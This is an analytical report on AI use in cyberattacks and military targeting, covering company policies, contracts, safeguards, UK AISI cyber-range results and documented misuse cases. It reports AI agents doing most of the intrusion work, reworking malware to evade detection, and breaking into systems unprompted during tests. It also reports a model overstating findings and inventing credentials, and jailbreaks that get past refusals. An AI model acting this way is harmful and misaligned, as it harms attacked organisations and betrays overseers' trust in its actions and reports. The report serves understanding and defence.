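# AI in Cyberattacks and Military Operations, and the Limits of Company Safety Policies

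## How companies set limits on attack and military uses of AI

A few private companies build the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sell them as general tools for writing, programming and research. Criminals and state hackers also use such models in cyberattacks, and armed forces use them to plan operations and sort through possible targets. For now, it is mostly the company that built a model that decides whether it may help someone break into a network or choose a target, and that checks whether the decision is followed.

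A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026 the panel concluded that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance", in which a company writes, applies and checks its own safety rules. It said that credibility requires external verification, in which a body the company does not control checks the company's safety claims. The panel could be right either because the companies write weak rules or because nobody outside can confirm that they keep decent ones.

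A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most people use one through a hosted service, where the model runs on computers the company owns or rents and every request passes through them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control. An AI agent is a model of either sort connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it carries out many steps towards a goal.

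An offensive cyber operation is unauthorised entry into, or disruption of, another party's computer systems, whether by a state, a criminal or an AI agent. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, is especially valuable to attackers. In military use, the main distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system ranks, summarises or recommends (possible targets, for example) and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on how much the person actually does, since an officer who approves a ranked list in a few seconds still formally makes the decision. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges in its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships that reviewers may defer to the system's output or lack the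 capacity to assess it.

### Why one model serves both sides

A company cannot leave the dangerous skills out of an AI model without also leaving out skills that defenders need. Attackers and defenders both have to find a program's flaws, and defenders also write exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) to learn how serious a flaw is.

Defenders and attackers may do the same work, finding flaws and developing exploits, until somebody sends off a patch or runs an exploit against a stranger's server. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, can do this work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped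 develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were new. OpenAI sent 304 critical Linux findings, with proposed patches, to the people who maintain the software. These figures are OpenAI's own.

Intelligence analysis can also serve either diplomacy or an attack. An analyst who asks for a summary of intercepted messages, with a list of everyone who visits a certain building, may be preparing a briefing for diplomats. With a location and a time added, the same summary is the beginning of a target file. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tries to draw a line between the two uses. In *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page from March, Anthropic wrote that it may let carefully selected government bodies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, while its bans on the design or use of weapons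 stay in place. OpenAI has declined to draw a categorical line between offence and defence, arguing that an operation can count as either "depending on its purpose, context, and intended effects".

The most important facts, such as who owns a server or what a summary is for, are often missing from the request. This is a problem for every method a company uses to limit attack and military uses of AI.

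### The usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which sets rules for what customers may do with the company's models, restricts both cyberattacks and military uses. The version that took effect on 12 November forbids customers to discover or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, create malware, or build automated tools for breaking into many systems at once. It exempts owner-authorised security testing and work within bug bounty programmes, in which an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. It also forbids weapons work, including software for targeting and fire control, and several kinds of tracking, including "battlefield management".

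OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, are briefer. OpenAI prohibits users from breaching someone else's system, from developing, procuring or using weapons, and from using its services for any national security or intelligence purpose "without our review and approval".

The company alone writes such a policy and can change it. Anthropic revises its policy every year, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update*, and OpenAI's public changelog has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. The company also enforces the policy. At Anthropic, the Safeguards Team does this and can warn customers or slow, limit or end their access. Customers who think OpenAI has enforced a rule wrongly appeal to OpenAI itself.

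Both companies also keep the power to make exceptions. OpenAI grants them case by case to specific partners. Anthropic may sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. In the March help page Anthropic set out what it weighs:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
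- what the agency's legal authorities are
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to the company
- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

Those are sensible things to weigh, but under this procedure Anthropic itself weighs them, including the last, which is a judgement about the quality of a government's institutions.

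### The safety framework

In addition to a usage policy, which governs customers, a company may publish a safety framework, which links levels of dangerous capability in its models to the safeguards it promises to apply. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Under such a framework, the company tests a new model, compares the results with thresholds it has set in advance, and commits to stronger protections if the model crosses one.

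OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the company rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find zero-days in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Under OpenAI's own rules, this rating required stronger safeguards.

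OpenAI was rewriting those same rules at the time. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* two weeks before the designation, when Astra had already come near the threshold. The rewrite does not necessarily loosen the rules, and Constantin also reported new monitoring that requires about 20 per cent more computing. Still, OpenAI can change the threshold that binds it.

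Enforcement is also mostly internal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Future of Life Institute panellists objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the advisory group, and they could not find a clear decision-maker at Google DeepMind. They credited Anthropic for having a designated officer and provisions on outside review of its risk reports, which is at least a step towards external verification. Four of the nine companies had published no framework.

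A "Critical" rating under a company's framework affects how tightly the company must guard a model against theft and misuse. Whether an army that has paid for access may use the model to pick targets is a separate matter, which depends on the usage policy and, above all, the contract.

### Contract terms

A contract is the only one of these instruments that the company does not write alone. The best-documented example is OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for the use of OpenAI's models in classified settings. They reached the deal on 27 February 2026, and OpenAI published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). What follows is therefore OpenAI's account of its own contract.

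Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to some listed limits. OpenAI had announced three red lines, or uses it said it would not permit under any contract, and one of them was directing autonomous weapons. The contract's version is narrower, excluding independent direction of such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes department policy, so it partly controls this limit. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, and that later changes to those rules would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its January 2023 date but attaches no date to the phrase about department policy.

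Both sides must agree to change a contract. OpenAI and the government amended theirs within three days, adding an explicit bar on deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, and that it does not expect this to happen. Termination ends the whole agreement rather than correcting a particular breach, and a company can use it only once it knows about the breach.

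### Technical safeguards

Written rules do nothing to a request at the moment it arrives. Technical safeguards do, and companies combine several kinds.

In refusal training, developers train a model before release to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate automated filters that score requests and answers for signs of misuse and can block them immediately. Account monitoring is slower and looks across many conversations for patterns that are not visible in any single message. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) states that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its policies, including through scams, covert influence campaigns and malicious cyber activity. OpenAI bans the accounts and shares its findings with partners when it sees fit.

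The remaining kind of limit restricts access to vetted users. It addresses the dual-use problem, since a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop professionals who test hospital networks. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to an access tier called Daybreak Red, for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses). OpenAI has also extended this approach to governments, and its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists trusted-access arrangements for cyber defence with EU institutions and eight countries, including Australia, Japan, France and Germany.

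The company's engineers design and run all of these safeguards and can retune them at any time. Unlike a change to a usage policy, which appears in a public document, a change to a classifier's settings does not have to be disclosed anywhere.

### An anonymous customer asks for help with an attack

Suppose someone who signed up with an email address and a payment card asks a hosted model to find a way into a hospital's network. The company's usage policy forbids this outright. Under its safety framework, the company had already determined how strong the protections around the model had to be. The user has accepted the same standard terms as every other customer and has no negotiated contract.

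The technical safeguards determine what happens next. The model may decline, and if it does not, a classifier may block the answer. The customer may then claim that the hospital hired them as a tester. The company cannot quickly verify this, so it can point to the verification programme and ask for evidence. A more careful attacker would split the job into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts. Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts to avoid detection, and account monitoring is the safeguard that might catch it. If the company does find such activity, it can cut off access.

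Companies are better placed to enforce their own limits when they host the model, because requests pass through their systems and their staff have both the means and a reason to inspect them. But a banned user can open another account or switch to an open-weight model, whose developer can't see the requests or cut off access. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the parameters can weaken it with further training. People outside the company learn mainly about the misuse that it caught and chose to report.

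### A military user works on a classified network

Suppose an intelligence officer works on a classified military network, which is separate from the public internet and open only to people with security clearance. The officer asks a contractor's software, in which the AI model is one of many components, to summarise the reports on a district and rank its buildings by military importance.

The company may have tailored its usage policy for this customer, so the public version may not apply. The contract that matters most to the officer may be the one between the contractor and the military, with the AI company supplying the contractor. The model still has its refusal training, unless the company has supplied a version trained differently. But classifiers work only if someone runs them inside that network, and account monitoring requires logs that the company's ordinary staff have no clearance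 to read. Even then, there may be nothing suspicious to catch, because the officer is an authorised user doing an assigned job, and a request to "rank these buildings" looks like analysis even if somebody later acts on the list.

A company can try to keep sight of how the military uses its model. OpenAI says that its Pentagon agreement allows deployment only through the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates, and with OpenAI staff who hold security clearances involved. It argues that this lets it verify, independently of the Pentagon, that nobody crosses its red lines, though nobody independent of OpenAI does the verifying. The cloud requirement also restricts autonomous weapons more than decision support. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the device itself, which the agreement rules out. But a model in the cloud can still support decisions,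 for example by sending an officer a ranked list of buildings.

In its July principles, OpenAI was more cautious about what it can see, writing that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. It also wrote that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process call for heightened scrutiny. OpenAI's definition of appropriate human judgement does not require a person to decide on each action the system takes, but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI looks to government oversight officials to monitor high-risk uses, with audit logs and similar tools where the risk warrants them, and says that companies should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee them. Such oversight would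 be a form of external verification, but it would check the government's conduct rather than the company's, and its effectiveness would depend on the officials' access and their willingness to look.

A company may know little about how a military uses its AI model. In June 2026, an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on whether the company's model had played a part in a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, citing a Bloomberg report, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had kept the final decision. He could say this without knowing what the model had contributed because the red line, as he described it, concerns only who makes the final decision, not how a target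 gets onto the target list.

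## Tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks

A company's ban on using its models to break into computer systems matters more as the models get better at it. Researchers test this ability in three main ways. The simplest is a single challenge, usually a capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Researchers also have models search real software and count the genuine flaws they find, though nobody knows how many there were to find. The most demanding test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack with many steps.

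The best models now do well on the single challenges. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

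High scores on single challenges can hide large differences between models, because an attack on a whole network needs many successes in a row. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with no second tries, would complete 32 steps in a row only about 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would do so about 72 per cent of the time. Real models can retry and recover, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why AISI went on to build ranges.

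### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network in which the model attempts a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in from outside.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version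 had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of that range.

It is tempting to conclude that the newer version was twice as good as the older one, but ten attempts cannot support that. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. With n attempts, a share p of successes and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

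The interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 of 10, and from about 31 to 83 per cent for 6 of 10. The two overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so both versions could have the same underlying success rate. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, but a direct comparison supports the same conclusion. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time.

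The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower is some evidence of that. But chance partly determines how models rank on such counts and whether a model reaches a safety threshold set at "half of ten runs".

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model.

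### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review its security design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including automated protection software, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

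On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs, after an infrastructure fault cut short one other run, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% Wilson interval |
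|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

A dozen runs are enough to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that always fails, but they can't distinguish the two Astra models by success rate. The two do differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for a GPT-6 Astra run, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released a little over two months later. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and computing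 costs at any of these levels would deter almost nobody.

AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Results on single challenges gave little indication of such a jump. Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, compared the same two generations in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on network attack challenges, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent against 85 on finding and exploiting flaws. Scores on evasion, or avoiding detection, barely differed, at 52 per cent against 51. This evasion result is probably the most important one for applying Zero Energy's findings to real networks, because Zero Energy hardly tested evasion. No human security team watched the network, and nobody responded to the intrusion.

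The test was easier than a real attack in other ways too. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting points inside and outside the network.

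Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI says a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve the results, and it treats its findings as a minimum.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. That seems fair, since many real networks have human defenders and many are less secure than Zero Energy.

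On a range, the researchers pick the target and tell the model what to obtain, whereas a criminal has to decide which organisation is worth attacking and then turn access into money or damage. Zero Energy also cannot show how many people want to carry out such attacks, or whether a model would attempt one unasked. AISI tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, who might need assistance with only a few difficult steps.

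### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models from different years. With that limit, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

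In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9 at the faster one. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years it would have grown by a factor of 8 at the slower rate and about 34 at the faster one.

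AISI checked whether the faster estimate depended on any one model by leaving out models one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. Estimates are less certain for the longest tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those have human timings. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they no longer show the limit of its abilities. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend, and in May AISI said it could not yet tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

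Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software-engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. The agreement supports these estimates less than it appears to, because Lyptus used METR's method and any weakness in time horizons as a measure would affect all the estimates.

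ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on AISI's research when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". The doubling times are evidence that models are quickly getting better at self-contained tasks, but AISI itself says the figures don't show when a model will be able to beat a defended network.

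### Flaws in real software

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, some of them decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic promised not to release the model to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let participating technology companies use the model to find and fix the flaws.

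The total of thousands of flaws is Anthropic's own count. AISI's evaluation that month supports the general claim that the model was unusually skilled, but AISI tested it on challenges and simulated networks and did not audit Anthropic's list. The best outside check on a reported flaw is for the software's maintainers to reproduce and fix it. Each fix confirms one flaw, so confirming thousands takes a long time and a lot of volunteer labour.

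Benchmarks that use flaws in real software have a different problem, which is that they become less informative as the flaws age. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on an Italian website, reports that the model scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may be easier to exploit, or the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to what the model can do with a flaw that nobody has written about. If accurate, 39 per cent is still high, since each success would be a working attack on a recent flaw.

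Defenders can use the same skill, and they have the advantage that once a maintainer fixes a flaw, every user can get the fix. OpenAI's reports to the Linux maintainers may therefore leave Linux safer. But users have to install the fix, and an attacker with a capable model can search for organisations that have not. The NCSC now advises patching exposed systems within hours rather than days, which is easier for big technology companies than for a local hospital.

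### Claims about broken encryption

Mythos Preview had already found mistakes in how several major cryptographic libraries implemented sound methods. A flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is more serious because correct programming does not remove it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results involving the mathematics. Using Mythos Preview, the company's researchers had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and found a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (a cipher in which both parties share a key). Neither result affected any system in use.

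By late November, rumours were circulating that an AI model had secretly broken the encryption that protects the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods that many governments hope will resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two lattice-based standards. The other three papers' results support the security of lattice-based systems. An internal research version of Claude found the papers' results.

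The attack is only theoretical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers who had reviewed the work called it completely impractical, because the quantum computer it requires would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains. *How to Respond* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a group of cryptographers formed to review the findings judged that the new attack would take more computation than known attacks. One reviewer told NPR that the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter", and Anthropic said that it had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

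On 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies confirmed that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They did not name the systems. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

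The NSA issued a separate, more urgent advisory to agencies that work with national security systems. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told agencies to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. It reasoned partly that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet could still expose secrets collected now.

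Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, responded the same day with OpenAI's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. They supported the government's call to adopt post-quantum standards sooner and said they were helping organisations do so, but did not announce any discovery.

Neither the agencies nor the companies claimed that AI had broken the encryption in everyday use, and experts say there is no evidence that it has, according to Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. It is less clear what the agencies did claim. They may have been referring to Anthropic's published papers or to something still unpublished. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that signed the joint statement, suggested that it was something unpublished.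 He wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

The agencies want organisations to adopt standards including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which is slight evidence that they don't believe Anthropic has broken either one. Beyond that, outsiders have to trust the companies and agencies that have seen the evidence. There are good reasons to keep an unpatched weakness secret for a while, but secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking how serious it is.

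### Better tools and downloadable models

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. AISI acknowledges that the simple harness in its time-horizon tests lowers the models' scores. This is a problem for company safety frameworks, because a company may rate a model as safe to release after testing it with one harness, and someone else can build a better one the following month.

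Open-weight models pose a more lasting problem because no company can withdraw them after release. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks, and estimates that such models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Haigh put the current lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

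Simple arithmetic gives similar dates. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a lag of 4 to 7 months would bring an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. This assumes that the lag stays the same and that developers keep publishing their best models, and neither is certain. If the estimate is roughly right, a company that restricts a dangerous model gives defenders about half a year to fix their systems. Its usage policy cannot extend that time, because the company does not control the open-weight model that catches up.

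### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI rated its models before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High" for cybersecurity. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the next level, "Critical". It rated Astra "Critical" in September.

A model qualifies as Critical under OpenAI's framework if it can either find and exploit zero-days in hardened targets without human direction, or devise and carry out new strategies for a whole attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Outside evaluators have reported different results on hardened targets. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said Zero Energy supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful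 risk to real systems, but found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was only partly hardened, as its lack of defenders and its setup error suggest. One outside evaluator supports the rating OpenAI gave Astra, and another might have thought it came too early, so on this evidence OpenAI did not rate the model in its own favor.

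Outsiders have confirmed less about Astra's safeguards than about its capabilities. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve in these tests still gets past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on its filters and account monitoring to catch the rest. AISI tested Astra on Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards disabled, so its results confirm the model's capabilities but not the refusal rate OpenAI reports.

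## Reported cyberattacks that used AI or were carried out by AI agents

Tests on simulated networks measure what a model can do, but not how people use it. Most of the public evidence about real attacks comes from the AI companies, which publish accounts of criminals and state hackers misusing their models. In July 2026 the companies also began to report that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, without anyone telling them to.

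### What a company can see of misuse

Companies base their misuse reports on accounts they have caught and banned. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was writing malware and other attack tools, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts were used for, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

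That figure covers only the people Anthropic caught. It leaves out attackers whose requests looked harmless and anyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one, including states that host their own models. A rise in bans would also be hard to interpret, because better filters catch more accounts even if the number of attackers hasn't grown.

### Two cases from 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the company had counted at least 17 victims, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. A person still directed the intrusions closely.

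Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation in which people did much less of the work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

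Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and which stolen data to keep. Anthropic inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but does not say what it is a percentage of, which makes the estimate hard to interpret. In one of its two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours on a task and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did between 1 and 14 per cent of the work in those examples. This may understate their part, because they made the critical decisions. Claude worked without approval between those decisions, and in the second example it copied and sorted data from a database before the operator reviewed anything.

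Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may be shrinking, given how well the Astra models did on AISI's Zero Energy range a year later.

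Several security researchers criticised the GTG-1002 report when it came out because outsiders could check almost nothing in it. Anthropic did not name any victims, explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state, or publish the technical traces that security firms usually share after an attack so that others can look for the same intruder. None of this suggests that Anthropic invented the campaign, but only Anthropic holds the logs behind the 80 to 90 per cent estimate and the claim that this was the first documented large-scale attack carried out mostly without people. Anthropic also argued in the report that the abilities attackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence, which is a reasonable argument but also one that helps Anthropic sell Claude.

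### Attackers in 2026

Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main espionage case concerns GTG-20006, a group whose behaviour Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. This time Anthropic published technical traces and named the group's malware. It also cited a July Microsoft report that described one of the methods used, and public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group.

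The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI agents also reworked the group's malware whenever security products began to detect it. Defenders have long relied on new detections to slow attackers down, but Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", recover faster than defenders can detect them.

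Other cases involved ordinary crime. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for around three weeks to attack others. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, which makes account bans less effective.

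Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop highlighted one supporting case, in which Chinese undergraduates ran an operation to produce exploits. The cases show that some lone operators can now run campaigns against many victims. It is unclear how common this is, because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The extra safeguards on those models may have worked, or the attackers may have done well enough without those models.

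The Chinese and Russian cases are among the best-documented examples of states using commercial AI models offensively. But misuse reports give a skewed picture of state use because they cover only states that break the company's rules. News reports have claimed that the US National Security Agency uses Mythos Preview. If it does, it uses the model as a customer, and a misuse report would not mention it.

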